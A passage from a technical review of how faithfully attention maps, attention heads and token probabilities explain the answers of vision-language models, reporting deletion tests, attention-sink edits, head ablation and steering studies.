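| Occlusion | 0.649 | 48.8% | 18.2% |
| Gradient-weighted relevancy | 0.656 | 36.8% | 17.1% |
| Attention, best layer | 0.380 | 18.8% | 3.0% |
| Attention rollout | 0.457 | 9.5% | 3.4% |
| Random | 0.486 | 8.2% | 4.5% |

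Combining a three-strip grid with a five-strip grid raised AnswerMap's agreement score to 0.853 with the same amount of compute. Attention scored below chance, which the team attributes to attention sinks.

The agreement test is weaker evidence than the deletion test. Pointing at an object and saying which strips contain it are similar tasks, so their results could agree without showing what an ordinary answer depends on. Attention partly passed the deletion test on TextVQA, where deleting the most attended cells changed more than twice as many answers as deleting random ones, but on GQA it changed slightly fewer answers than random deletion did.

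AnswerMap worked about equally well on three other models. Deleting the region it identified changed 51.1% of TextVQA answers for Qwen3-VL-8B, 45.8% for Qwen3-VL-30B and 50.4% for InternVL3.5-8B. Occlusion was within one percentage point of AnswerMap on all three, so AnswerMap's main advantage on these models is that it needs a quarter as many runs. Attention had an agreement score of 0.634 on Qwen3-VL-8B, better than on the 4-billion-parameter model, so attention does not score below chance on every model.

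Because AnswerMap needs only the probabilities of "yes" and "no", it also works on commercial models whose interfaces return them. The team ran it on OpenAI's GPT-6-sol with a picture of two trucks, asking for the one with the number 14. An eight-by-eight map from 16 calls covered both trucks. Combining several grids, with 58 calls in total, narrowed the map to the correct truck. The team shows a few such examples but no scores for this model.

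The map comes from separate runs on strips of the image, so it doesn't record how the model arrived at its original answer. It can still help explain errors. When Qwen3-VL-4B said that an absent object was present, deleting the map's region changed the answer 69.5% of the time, compared with 11.2% for a random region. Many of these false claims apparently depended on something in the picture, perhaps a similar-looking object. Giving the model a close-up of the map's region as a second image corrected half of its 42 wrong answers on 500 TextVQA questions, but it also made some right answers wrong, so accuracy rose only from 91.6% to 92.4%.

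### Better maps from the same attention weights

To make its maps, *Saliency-R1* (Gong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) multiplies each attention weight by the value vector it scales and calculates how much the result directly raises the logit of the word the model wrote. The maps therefore reflect the vector's length and direction as well as the attention weight. The paper compares this method with others on Qwen2.5-VL-3B's descriptions of 1,000 photographs. The scores measure how probable the original text remains under the model, scaled so that the full image gives 100 and a blank image gives 0.

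| Map | Top 30% of pixels deleted (lower is better) | Only the top 30% inserted (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Raw attention | 73.5 | 16.0 |
| Attention rollout | 58.5 | 38.4 |
| Token activation map (TAM) | 73.3 | 45.2 |
| Layer-wise relevance (ATTN-LRP) | 52.9 | 45.7 |
| Gong and colleagues' map | 50.3 | 45.2 |

TAM measures how strongly each visual token activates the generated word, and ATTN-LRP traces the word's score backwards through the layers. Both did better than raw attention on insertion, but only ATTN-LRP clearly did on deletion. Rollout also did much better than raw attention in this comparison, although it was barely better than random on TextVQA in AnswerMap's tests. The comparison didn't include random regions, so it ranks the maps but doesn't show whether raw attention did better than chance. *Seeing It or Not?* (2025) also found that combining relevance across layers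 was more stable than using one layer's attention, but it tested only eight examples.

Fu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Bits, Not Boxes*, keep the attention weights but remove what doesn't depend on the question. They run the model once with the question and once with a request for a general description, then compare each head's attention on every patch. If a patch's share of attention is 1% under the general request and 4% under the question, its score is log₂ 4, or 2 bits. A patch that gets 40% under the general request and 38% under the question scores −0.07 bits and is discarded, although it would be the brightest spot on an ordinary heatmap. The method also gives more weight to layers where the question moves attention around the image.

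On questions about objects in everyday photographs, the map's peak was on the right object 72% of the time, against 22% for average attention. The map also ranked first in nearly every combined deletion and insertion test on these photographs. On TextVQA, four other maps did better, including average attention and gradient-weighted relevancy. Fu and colleagues do not establish the cause. One possibility is that the object named in the question is not always where the answer is. For "What brand is this phone?", a map that highlights the whole phone covers the right object but may rank the logo no higher than the rest of the phone.

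Plain attention, without the corrections that seemed necessary for photographs, has also had some success. *Attention-Guided Saliency Maps for Interpreting Visualization Literacy in VLMs* (Hutchinson, Mehdaoui and Madhyastha, 2026) studies questions about charts. For each word of the answer, the method combines the attention on the visual tokens over all heads and layers and projects it back onto the chart. It is fast because it needs no gradients. The paper reports that a deletion test confirmed that the maps are faithful to the model's behaviour. Charts may be an easier case than photographs, since a value often appears in only one bar or label and much of the remaining area is empty.

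Zheng, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *VAttnPO*, hid words instead of patches. They had Qwen3-VL-8B write out its reasoning for 200 questions and marked the part of each image that the model attended to when given the correct answer. They then blocked the model from reading the words in its reasoning that had the most attention on that part. This lowered the probability of the final answer by about one standard deviation more than blocking random words or words at similar positions. Attention at a single layer thus identified words that affected the answer. But those words may matter because they state the decisive fact, such as "the sign is red", so the result doesn't show that the model took the fact from the marked region.

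### Attention trained to find the evidence

The largest effect comes from a module added to a model to find visual evidence. In *Decompose, Look, and Reason*, Zhu, Cheng and Zhao (2026) extended Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking so that it first writes a smaller question, such as what colour an object is. The module then uses cross-attention to collect relevant information from the image and returns it as 32 vectors, which the model has in its context as it continues reasoning.

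During the last stage of training, the model received a reward of 1 for a correct answer, plus up to 0.1 more if the module's attention resembled a map from SigLIP, a separate model that matches images with text. It received no reward for a wrong answer, however closely the attention matched SigLIP's map.

Zhu and colleagues tested the module on V\*, a benchmark about small details in large photographs. Accuracy was 83.8% with intact images. Masking random regions lowered it by 6.1 points, while masking the same number of the regions the module attended to most lowered it by 47.3 points, to 36.5%. Fu and colleagues put random guessing on V\* at 36.0%, so the model did little better than guessing when the most-attended regions were hidden.

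The result shows that the module's attention covers evidence the model needs, but not that the model gets this evidence through the module. The language model also receives the image in the usual way, so masking the photograph hides the detail from it as well as from the module. A separate object detector that drew a box around the right detail might do just as well on this test. To check whether the module matters, one would have to leave the image intact and change only the module's 32 vectors.

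The benchmark also makes a large gap more likely because its questions are about small details. A random mask will usually miss the detail, while a mask that covers it makes the question unanswerable. The gap would probably be smaller for questions about a whole scene.

Training can also change how much a model's answers depend on the image regions its ordinary attention highlights. *NAS-PO* (2026) uses attention on the image as part of the training signal. Its test removes the 15% of patches with the most attention, then the 15% with the least, and compares how many answers change. The least attended patches are an easier comparison than random ones because they may be mostly blank background. Even so, the difference was 31 percentage points after this training, more than double the 13 points after standard reinforcement learning.

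### Grey patches, layers and heads

The results of all these tests depend on what replaces the hidden region. *A matter of attitude* (2023) points out that a pixel can't be deleted, only replaced, and that any replacement value introduces unknown biases. A black square affects a bright area more than a dark one. A grey square on an X-ray might look like a medical finding. The model may also react to the altered image looking strange rather than to the missing evidence.

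Several teams checked for this by using more than one kind of replacement. On TextVQA, hiding AnswerMap's region changed 53.4% of answers with grey and 54.0% with blur, while hiding the region chosen by attention changed 18.8% with grey and 19.3% with blur. On the chest X-rays, no replacement produced a positive correlation for attention, and hiding CheXagent's box had a larger effect with blur than with grey. Fu and colleagues also ranked patches by how much detail they contained, because hiding detailed areas might do more damage whatever the question. These rankings did poorly, so texture doesn't explain the success of their map. The shade of grey is unlikely to explain the main results, although blurred rectangles also look unnatural.

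Removing visual tokens avoids the odd-looking picture, but the remaining tokens may still describe the missing object.

The choice of layer has a larger effect. AnswerMap tested all 36 layers of Qwen3-VL-4B and found that attention at layer 15 agreed best with the model's pointing. It used the same layer for the deletion test, although a different one might have done better there. Fu and colleagues found that the useful layers differ between models and sometimes between datasets. In InternVL3-1B, the layers their method favoured worked well for objects described in a phrase but less well for simple questions about presence and colour.

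Averaging over heads is another possible reason for poor results. When Fu and colleagues used labelled examples to pick the three best heads in each model, the attention peaked on the right object 62% of the time, compared with 22% for the average of all heads. AnswerMap tried to select heads separately for each picture, without labelled examples, and got results no better than noise. Its low scores for attention therefore apply to whole layers, and a few well-chosen heads might still pass.

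### When attention passes

*AnswerMap* cites *Visual attention faithfulness in vision-language models is heterogeneous* (Song et al., 2026), which found that the faithfulness of attention varies by input and that often no single attended region is necessary. An average can hide this variation. If deleting the most attended region changes 19% of answers, attention could be an excellent guide for about a fifth of the pictures and useless for the rest. The unchanged answers would also include cases like the picture with two stop signs, where the model attended to real evidence that had a substitute.

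Results probably differ between datasets partly because the evidence for an answer is more concentrated in some than in others. On TextVQA, a word on a sign often appears only once, so covering it removes the answer. GQA asks about objects and their relations, and covering one region usually leaves other clues. Hiding the regions picked by AnswerMap, occlusion or gradient-weighted relevancy changed less than half as many answers on GQA as on TextVQA, so the lower figures can't be due only to bad maps. But attention did no better than random on GQA, while the other three maps clearly did.

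Results also depend on the size of the visual evidence. Fu and colleagues gave models a close-up of the region with the highest average attention, along with the full image in most cases. Accuracy on TextVQA rose from 56.4% to 63.2%, slightly more than with Fu and colleagues' own map. On V\*, it rose from 44.2% to 44.7%. The close-ups contained the relevant small details only 17% of the time, because attention in most of the models peaked in a corner of the picture. A method can therefore seem faithful on one benchmark and fail on another with the same models.

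A model can attend to the right part of an image and still not use the image to answer. Fine-tuning MedGemma raised the share of X-rays where attention peaked inside the radiologist's outline from 7.2% to 42.9%. Yet the version with all layers fine-tuned gave the same answer without the image up to 77.9% of the time. The correlation between its attention and the effect of hiding patches was also the most negative of the three original comparisons. Its training had rewarded consistent answers, not the use of visual evidence.

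Zhu and colleagues rewarded attention to the evidence only when the answer was also correct, which may be why their module did so well. A version trained without the attention reward scored 82.6% on V\*, only 1.2 points lower than the full system. They report the masking test only for the full system. Running it on the other version would show whether the attention reward made the map faithful or whether the module had learned to find the evidence from the reward for correct answers alone.

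## Experiments on single attention heads and attention sinks

Many of the poor results for attention came from averaging over every head in a layer, but Fu and colleagues got much better maps from three well-chosen heads. Averages are misleading partly because most heads contribute little to locating objects, and partly because of attention sinks, which *AnswerMap* identifies as the cause of attention's below-chance scores. Researchers have tested both explanations by editing or switching off parts of the attention mechanism.

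### How an average hides the object

Averaging attention across heads dilutes the signal from the one head that attends to an object, and it can also make a different part of the image look brightest. Suppose one of a layer's 32 heads puts 0.60 of its attention on a traffic light, ten put 0.30 each on the same patch of empty sky, and the others put none on either. The average is 0.019 for the light and 0.094 for the sky, so the sky looks five times as bright.

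*Attention Sinks in VLMs Are Borrowed, Not Seen* (Zhang, Martin and colleagues, 2026) found a similar division between heads. Heads that put most of their image attention on sinks gave the object in question about a tenth of the attention it would have received from an even spread. Heads that put less than half on sinks gave the object 10 to 30 times its even share.

### Sinks in LLaVA

Kang, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *See What You Are Told*, noticed that LLaVA-1.5-7B attends to the same few patches whether the word it is processing is "knife" or "cup". Most of these patches are in the background. Their hidden states have extreme values at two fixed places in the vector, entries 1415 and 2533, and so does the marker at the start of the input, a well-known sink in text models. The team turned this into a score for a hidden state *x* with *D* entries:

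$$\phi(x) = \max_{d \in \{1415,\,2533\}} \frac{|x_d|}{\sqrt{\frac{1}{D}\sum_{i} x_i^2}}$$

A visual token with a score of at least 20 counts as a sink. For example, a token scores 30 if its entry 1415 is 45 and the denominator, which measures the typical size of an entry, is 1.5.

Blocking attention from the text positions to the sinks hardly changed performance, whereas blocking attention to the same number of random visual tokens lowered it considerably. Despite their large attention weights, the sinks also added much shorter vectors to the text positions than other visual tokens did.

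The team then tried redistributing 60% of the sinks' attention among the other visual tokens, in proportion to the attention those tokens already receive. They did this only in heads that give the image at least 0.2 of their attention and mostly avoid visual sinks. Accuracy on POPE rose from 84.8% to 85.9% for LLaVA-1.5-7B, and most gains on other benchmarks were also small. When they applied the method to all heads, the model could no longer produce answers and scored zero on all three benchmarks in that comparison. Many heads evidently depend on attention to the sink tokens, even though these tokens contain little information about the picture.

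Some attention sinks may contain information about the image. Luo, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *To Sink or Not to Sink*, traced a second kind of sink to the image encoder, which typically produces three to five tokens per image with unusually long vectors. In LLaVA-7B, these tokens have extreme values at entries 982, 2494 and 3263 instead, and receive about seven times as much attention as ordinary visual tokens. They also summarise the scene: when the team converted them into words for 300 pictures of cats, "cat" and related words dominated.

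Luo and colleagues also ran the model with only the encoder's sinks as visual input, and with all visual input except those sinks. With the sinks alone, the model did well on questions that called for an overall impression of a simple image, while removing them helped on questions about details. Luo and colleagues suggest that Kang and colleagues may have mixed up the effects of the two kinds of sink. The score above uses only entries 1415 and 2533, so a method based on it could miss the encoder's sinks and even give them extra attention. Kang and colleagues' masking result is therefore best read as applying to sinks that arise in the language model.

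### Where the borrowed attention comes from

Zhang and colleagues studied ten newer models on V\*, the benchmark about small details in large photographs, which includes a box around each target. They defined a sink as an image token outside the box that receives at least 100 times the attention it would get if attention were spread evenly over the image. With 3,300 image tokens, that is about 3% of all attention on the image. In seven models, a handful of sinks received between a quarter and four fifths of the image attention at the layer where sinks were strongest.

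The language model seems to determine whether these sinks appear. Sinks received 2% of the image attention in InternVL3-8B and 24% in InternVL3.5-8B, which has the same image encoder but a different language model. This result doesn't rule out the encoder sinks that Luo and colleagues found in LLaVA, which was not among the ten models.

A language model usually sends a large part of its attention to one text position, often the first token, which Zhang and colleagues call the text-sink. The text-sink's key attracts almost any query, whatever its content. They found that the keys of visual sinks point in nearly the same direction, and they propose that visual sinks attract attention for the same reason.

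An experiment on 20 images supports this. Removing that direction from the sinks' keys at one layer of Qwen3-VL-8B cut the sinks' share of image attention from 68% to zero, while removing a random direction left it at 66%. Giving eight random image tokens the text sink's key raised their share from zero to 97%.

To clean a whole attention map, the team edits the keys at every layer. If *û* is a vector of length 1 in the direction of the text-sink's key, and *m* is the median of *k*·*û* over all image tokens, each suspected sink gets a new key:

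$$k_j \leftarrow k_j - (k_j \cdot \hat{u} - m)\,\hat{u}$$

If *û* = (1, 0), the key is (6, 2) and the median is 0.5, the new key is (0.5, 2). The sink no longer attracts an unusual amount of attention, but the rest of its key and its entire value vector stay the same. The table shows the effect on V\* for the four models that had strong sinks and whose layers all attend to the whole context.

| Model | Most attended image token lies on the target | Question's attention on the text-sink | Correct answers |
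|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 0% → 47% | 57% → 67% | 73% → 73% |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 0% → 41% | 54% → 68% | 73% → 73% |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 0% → 72% | 44% → 65% | 71% → 68% |
| Pixtral-12B | 0% → 16% | 40% → 51% | 50% → 50% |

The target became the brightest spot without gaining any attention, because nothing brighter remained. The sinks' attention went back to the text-sink. The answers barely changed because the sinks had contributed little to the attention output. At their strongest layer, the sinks held 29 to 77% of the image attention but accounted for only 3 to 16% of the output's length.

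Zhang and colleagues also tried moving the sinks' attention to the rest of the image, as Kang and colleagues had done. In Qwen3-VL-8B this raised attention on the target by a factor of up to 2.6, but accuracy stayed flat. This counts against the common idea that models err because they attend too little to the image.

The edit isn't safe for every model. Most layers of Gemma-4 attend only to nearby tokens, so they can't reach the text-sink, and image tokens act as sinks instead. These image tokens have value vectors of ordinary size and dominate the output of their layers. Editing them changed the predictions of Gemma-4-12B considerably and didn't make the map cleaner. Qwen3-VL-2B had only weak sinks, but the edit lowered its accuracy from 68% to 61%, apparently because it created a new sink in an early layer. Leaving the first quarter of the layers unedited restored most of the lost accuracy.

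### Why deleting the brightest tokens can backfire

Blanking out every token that receives a suspicious amount of attention would be much simpler. Zhang and colleagues tested this on 100 images without using the target boxes to choose which tokens to delete. The first three numeric columns give the share of images whose brightest token lies on the target, averaged over the upper half of the layers.

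| Model | Original map | Tokens above 100 times the even share deleted | Key edit | Deleted tokens that lay on the target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 0% | 20% | 45% | 5% |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 0% | 18% | 66% | 2% |
| InternVL3.5-2B | 57% | 47% | 56% | 86% |
| InternVL3-8B | 62% | 50% | 61% | 85% |

In the last two models, which have few sinks, most of the tokens with very high attention weights were the target itself. Lowering the threshold to ten times the even share reduced both models to 5%. A high weight therefore can't distinguish a sink from a token the model has good reason to attend to, but the key's direction usually can.

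Choosing a suitable layer may work as well as the edit. On the unedited maps, the best layer of Qwen3-VL-8B peaked on the target in 80% of images, and the best layer of InternVL3.5-8B did so in 62%. Both figures are somewhat inflated because the team used the boxes of the same images to choose the layer. No layer worked in Pixtral-12B because one sink was brighter than the target in every layer.

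A clean attention map matters most when a later step depends on it. Zhang and colleagues gave models a close-up of the most attended region whenever they became uncertain while reasoning. With Qwen3-VL-8B on V\*, the close-up missed the target 78% of the time when it came from the original map and 10% with the cleaned one. Across the 28 combinations of model and benchmark tested with both maps, accuracy rose by 2.9 points with the original map and 4.1 with the cleaned one.

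### Three heads that locate objects

In *Your Large Vision-Language Model Only Needs A Few Attention Heads* (2025), Kang, Kim and colleagues, who also described visual sinks in LLaVA, searched for heads that find objects. They gave models 1,000 pictures from RefCOCO, a dataset of photographs with phrases that each describe one object, and recorded each head's attention from the last word of the phrase.

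For every picture, they discarded the heads that gave the image little attention; for LLaVA-1.5-7B the cutoff was 0.24. They marked the patches with above-average attention in each remaining head and grouped neighbouring ones into regions. If region *i* contains a share *P*ᵢ of the marked patches, the spatial entropy is

$$H = -\sum_i P_i \log P_i$$

The entropy is 0 when the patches form one region and 0.50 when they form two regions with 80% and 20% of the patches. Unlike the entropy that Mann and colleagues used, it takes into account whether patches touch. For each picture, the ten heads with the lowest entropy got a point, and the heads with the most points overall became the localization heads.

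Three attention heads are enough to draw a box around the described object. With LLaVA-1.5-13B, 87.2% of the boxes on the RefCOCO validation set were correct, meaning that their overlap with the reference box was at least half of the area the two boxes covered together. Shikra-13B, which was trained to write out such boxes, reached 87.8%.

The method has to use the same three heads for every picture. When the most compact heads were chosen separately for each picture, accuracy fell to 67.4%, because a head can focus tightly on the wrong thing. This fits with Mann and colleagues' finding that the compactness of attention is almost useless for predicting whether an answer is right. Even good heads can be imprecise. When the model was asked for the third banana from the right, one localization head covered both the third and the fourth.

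### Switching heads off

A head that attends to the object may still have no effect on what the model writes. *Retrieval Heads Meet Vision* tested this by setting the output of selected heads to zero. The team scored each head by how much attention it gave to the described object while the model wrote the coordinates of a box, and called the highest-scoring heads visual retrieval heads. The table shows the percentage of correct boxes on RefCOCO.

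| Model | All heads on | 20 random heads off | 5 retrieval heads off | 10 off | 20 off |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 86.2 | 86.1 | 79.3 | 9.7 | 7.5 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 91.3 | 91.1 | 84.1 | 33.4 | 20.4 |
| InternVL3-8B | 93.6 | 92.5 | 50.7 | 12.4 | 8.8 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 90.5 | 88.9 | 83.6 | 64.5 | 32.1 |

With twenty heads switched off, only about 2% of the total, the models still wrote properly formatted coordinates, but for the wrong place. The heads seem to compensate for one another, since Qwen2.5-VL-7B lost 7 points with five switched off and 77 with ten. Switching off one head at a time would therefore have shown almost no effect.

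The misplaced boxes are better evidence than the attention maps averaged without these heads. Those maps largely no longer highlight the object, but the team chose the heads for their attention to the object, so an average without them was bound to highlight it less.

The effect carries over to other tasks. Switching off heads chosen on RefCOCO lowered Qwen3-VL-8B's score from 74.8% to 51.0% on questions about object attributes and from 88.4% to 74.5% on counting. Switching off random heads changed the scores by about a point. Heads in the same positions also matter across models that share a language model. Switching off the heads found in Magma-8B lowered LLaVA-NeXT-Llama3-8B's score from 85.8% to 5.8%, although the two models have different image encoders.

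The tokens from which a researcher measures attention affect how well the scores identify critical heads. Switching off the top 20 heads in Qwen3-VL-8B left accuracy at 20.4% when the team scored heads by attention from the output, but at 51.1% when it scored them by attention from the prompt. Localization heads, which the earlier method identifies from the last word of the prompt, were also less critical than retrieval heads in all four models.

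### Redirecting what the model describes

Gandikota and Bau (2026), in *Gaze Heads*, went a step further and controlled where heads attend. They worked with comic strips of six panels, which make it easy to tell what a description refers to. They asked Qwen3-VL-8B about each panel in turn and gave every head a gaze score, the average attention it placed on the panel in question:

$$\text{gaze score} = \frac{1}{6}\sum_{k=1}^{6} A_{kk}$$

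Here *A*ₖₖ is the attention on panel *k* when the question is about panel *k*. The gaze heads are the top 100 of the model's 1,152 heads, or 8.7%. Most are in layers 20 to 28 of 36. When the model described a whole strip, their attention moved from panel to panel along with the text.

To redirect these heads, Gandikota and Bau added a large number to the attention scores of one panel before the softmax and subtracted it from those of the others. They then asked the model what the main event of the strip was, and another AI model judged which panel the answer matched best. Over 3,000 trials on 500 new strips, the answer matched the chosen panel 83.1% of the time. When they redirected 100 other heads from similar layers, it matched 14.6% of the time, about the same as guessing. Redirecting all heads produced gibberish, and the match rate fell to 0.9%.

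Redirecting the heads also works while the model is writing. When the target changed every 50 tokens, the model kept numbering its panels 1, 2, 3 but described whichever panel the heads were directed at. On ordinary photographs, directing the heads at an object's bounding box made the model name that object 76.5% of the time, compared with 25.9% when other heads were used.

Not every model responds this way. Three other model families reached 63 to 69%, but LLaVA-1.5-13B reached only 39.0% and Bunny-3B 8.3%. Gandikota and Bau suspect that gaze heads develop only if the image encoder is trained together with the language model. But LLaVA-1.5 has localization heads that work well on photographs, so part of the gap may arise because it received the strips squashed into a small square, with each panel four tokens wide.

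### What steering shows about an ordinary answer

These experiments show that certain heads can determine which region the model writes about, but not whether the heads' attention weights in normal use reveal what determined the answer.

A model might be shown a picture of a banana and a plum and asked, "What colour is the banana?" Its gaze heads attend to the banana and it answers "yellow". If a researcher redirects the heads to the plum, the model might answer "purple". That would show the heads can select the object, but the original "yellow" could still have come from what the model learned about bananas in training. A picture of a blue banana would be a better test. If the model still answers "yellow" while its gaze heads attend to the banana, their attention didn't decide the answer.

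Redirection also puts heads in a state they would rarely reach on their own. For example, if a head has 0.3 of its attention on the chosen panel, 0.3 on the other panels and 0.4 on the text, adding and subtracting 10 as described leaves more than 99.9% of its attention on the chosen panel and almost none on the text. Switching heads off is also unnatural, because later layers may depend on the missing input. Neither experiment reproduces the small differences in attention between ordinary questions.

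They also do not show that the model understood the region. The judge in the comic experiment had to name the best-matching panel, so an answer that got the details of that panel wrong could still count as a success. *Retrieval Heads Meet Vision* acknowledges that its method shows where the model takes evidence from but not what it reads there. The paper suggests copying internal values from one run into another. A researcher could run the model on a photograph with a green light and on a copy with a red one, then transfer only the retrieval heads' outputs from the second run to the first. If the answer changes to "red", those heads carried the colour.

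### Choosing heads and testing them on similar data

When more than a thousand heads are compared, some will seem to locate the object by chance. Suppose the object fills a tenth of each picture and every head's attention peaks at a random point. Over 20 pictures, about 13 of 1,152 heads will still peak on the object at least six times, which is three times the expected rate. On new pictures, those heads would peak on the object only about one time in ten.

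The results above are too large and consistent to be accidents of this kind. *Retrieval Heads Meet Vision* reports almost identical accuracy whether or not the evaluation includes the 200 pictures used to choose the heads. Gandikota and Bau chose their heads on published comics and tested them on newly generated ones, but they also used the test comics to find the best number of heads. Performance was 63.2% with 50 heads, 83.1% with 100 and 75.6% with 150, so the headline figure is the best of several. It also comes from the best of five wordings of the question, the worst of which gave 64.7%.

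Testing on new pictures of the same kind only partly solves this problem. RefCOCO and its two sister datasets all test whether a model can find the object that a phrase describes, so heads that do well on all three may be specialized for that task. Kang and colleagues' test on ReasonSeg is more informative because finding the object requires reasoning or general knowledge. The localization heads of LLaVA-1.5-7B scored 48.7 on it, almost the same as a version of the model trained for the task (48.8).

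Different selection rules also find different heads. In Qwen3-VL-8B, only one of the top ten gaze heads was also among the top ten localization heads, and the two top-100 lists shared 26 heads. Researchers who report what "the heads that look at the object" do should therefore say how they chose them. The HeadVis experiments give another reason for caution, because a head with an obvious function in one kind of text had other functions elsewhere.

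### Advice for reading attention

Anyone who wants to use attention maps as evidence can avoid most of these problems with a few precautions:

1. Start with layers between about half and three quarters of the way through the language model. The retrieval heads of all four models in the table lie between 47% and 71% of the depth. In the first quarter, attention rarely finds the object, and in many models sinks dominate the later layers. If some layers attend only to nearby tokens, read the ones that attend to the whole context.
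2. Choose a small, fixed set of heads with labelled examples, and measure attention from the tokens of the answer. Five to ten examples recovered nearly the same retrieval heads as 200. Settle the number of heads on separate data before the test.
3. Look for sinks by asking an unrelated question about the same image. Tokens that stay bright are suspects, and a key that points the same way as the text-sink's key makes the case much stronger. Don't delete tokens just for being bright.
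4. Use the key edit only in a separate run that draws the map, and check that it leaves the answers unchanged. If the answers do change, the model was using those tokens.
5. Compare the chosen heads with others from the same layers, and ideally with heads that attend to the image just as much but elsewhere. The choice of control can matter a great deal: when Gandikota and Bau drew the control heads from the lower half of the gaze scores, the control's success rate rose from 14.6% to 38.6%.
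6. Repeat the test on another kind of question, and change the picture as well as the heads.

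## Token probabilities compared with the written answer

Most of the attention experiments judged their results by what the model wrote, which doesn't show how close the decision was. A model writes "yes" whether it gives that word a probability of 0.51 or 0.99. Token probabilities show the difference if the researcher reads the right tokens at the right generation step. They are much less reliable as evidence that an answer came from the image.

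### Margins between answers

The answer margin is the difference between the log-probabilities of two answers. It is log 0.51 − log 0.49 = 0.04 for the hesitant "yes" and log 0.99 − log 0.01 = 4.6 for the confident one.

Some studies subtract one option's probability directly from another's. *Explicit Abstention Knobs for Predictable Reliability in Video Question Answering* (2026) takes the probabilities that Gemini 2.0 Flash gives to the option letters A to E, rescales them to add up to 1, and uses the difference between the two highest as the margin. If A has 0.55, B has 0.35 and the other three have 0.10 combined, the margin is 0.20.

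The two versions differ most when the model is nearly certain. If "yes" rises from 0.98 to 0.998 and "no" falls from 0.02 to 0.002, the plain difference grows from 0.96 to 0.996, but the log margin grows from 3.9 to 6.2. The log version is therefore better at detecting small effects of changing the picture.

### Scoring candidate answers

In likelihood scoring, the researcher lists the possible answers, computes the probability of each, and counts the most probable one as the model's choice. *SAGE* (2026) uses a version of this to test whether models can match an ambiguous word to the right one of ten pictures. It shows the model one picture at a time, asks whether the picture fits the intended meaning, and computes

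$$\text{score} = \frac{P(\text{YES})}{P(\text{YES}) + P(\text{NO})}$$

If "YES" has a probability of 0.30 and "NO" 0.10, the score is 0.75. The scores rank all ten pictures, whereas written answers could leave several tied at "YES". AnswerMap scores its image strips the same way.

Longer answers are harder to score. Multiplying the token probabilities favours short answers, because every extra token lowers the product. Averaging them avoids this but can hide a low-probability token. For three tokens with probabilities of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.3, the product is 0.24 and the average is 0.70. *Small Vision-Language Models Know When They Are Wrong But Cannot Say So* (2026) uses the average as its measure of internal confidence.

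The same answer can also have several wordings. *Overconfidence and Calibration in Medical VQA* (2026) gives the example of "left ventricle", "the left ventricular region" and "left". If these have probabilities of 0.25, 0.20 and 0.15, the right answer has a total probability of 0.60. But a wrong answer with a single wording and a probability of 0.40 would still rank above each of them.

A model's measured accuracy can depend heavily on which text is scored. Li, Qiu and Xu (2026), in *Reasoning Instructions Can Break Answer Decoding in Vision-Language Models*, tested Qwen2.5-VL-7B on ScienceQA, a set of multiple-choice science questions, about half of which include a picture. The model got 80.8% right when they compared the probabilities of the option letters, and 52.3% when they compared the probabilities of the options' full text, adjusted for length.

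### Do probabilities reveal what a model knows?

The best-known argument for reading probabilities directly comes from research on text models. Hu and Levy (2023), in *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models*, compare two ways to test a model on English grammar. One is to give it "The keys to the cabinet" and check whether "are" is more probable than "is" as the next word. The other is to ask it which word is likely to come next. The second test also depends on the model's ability to interpret the question and report the answer.

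Hu and Levy compared direct probabilities with prompted answers on six models, the largest of which were versions of GPT-3 and GPT-3.5. The tasks were to predict a sentence's last word, choose the more plausible of two words, and judge sentences singly and in pairs. Direct probabilities nearly always did best. The two methods agreed less the more a task or prompt differed from plain word prediction. Hu and Levy conclude that a wrong answer to a prompt is not conclusive evidence that a model lacks the knowledge.

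This resembles the case of a vision-language model that registers a detail but doesn't use it in its answer. However, Hu and Levy also scored most of the prompted questions by token probabilities, such as "Yes" against "No", so reading the probability of "yes" on POPE is closer to their prompted condition than to the direct measurement they recommend. Comparing the probabilities the model assigns to "a chicken with two legs" and "a chicken with three legs" as descriptions of the picture would be closer to direct measurement.

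Later work on text models suggests that the advantage of direct probabilities depends on model size. *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models* (2024) attributes the gap between direct probabilities and prompted answers to the extra demands of answering a prompt. Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, tested 21 models on grammar. Direct probabilities did better than prompting in models with fewer than 70 billion parameters but worse in larger ones. Both methods were accurate, but they agreed only weakly on individual items (a kappa of about 0.25, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect). A model's prompted answers predicted its own sentence probabilities no better than they predicted those of a very similar model.

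Bondielli, Passaro and colleagues (2026), in *Likelihood Ranking doesn't Scale Like Prompting in LLMs*, found the same reversal with general knowledge. They turned the options of multiple-choice questions into statements and checked which statement each of 95 models assigned the highest probability. Accuracy on this measure rose slowly with model size, while the accuracy of prompted answers rose steeply and overtook it.

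Token probabilities and written answers may differ partly because a sentence's probability also depends on how usual its form is. *Prompts and probabilities in the linguistic assessment of language models* (Pasternak, 2026) tested whether 17 models understand emphasis, as in "Mary only gave her teacher a BOOK" and "Mary only gave her TEACHER a book". Sentence probabilities beat chance in every model, but in the larger Gemma 4 models, asking which sentence fitted the context worked much better. Pasternak suspects that models rarely add emphasis unprompted, which makes both sentences improbable and the comparison noisy. In line with this, when random symbols replaced capitals and italics, accuracy fell proportionally more for sentence probabilities than for asking the model to choose.

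The same could happen with pictures that contradict common knowledge. "A chicken with three legs" is an unusual phrase, so a low probability may reflect its rarity even if the model has detected the third leg.

### When the first token is not the answer

The main argument against relying on probabilities also comes from research on text models. Many benchmarks ask for an option letter and compare the probabilities of the letters at the start of the reply. In *My Answer is C*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024) checked whether the most probable letter matched the answer the model then wrote. On 414 survey questions about public issues, the two differed 66.2% of the time for Llama2-7b-Chat and as little as 13.3% of the time for the 70-billion-parameter version.

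Some of the mismatches occurred when the model refused to answer in writing but its first-token probabilities still favored one option. Mismatches also occurred on questions with correct answers. On MMLU, a collection of exam questions, Llama2-7b-Chat's first-token choice and written answer disagreed 51.4% of the time. Its accuracy was 41.0% when scored by the written answer and 34.9% when scored by the first token. One version of Mistral-7b had a mismatch rate of only 10.2%, and its accuracy was nearly the same under both methods.

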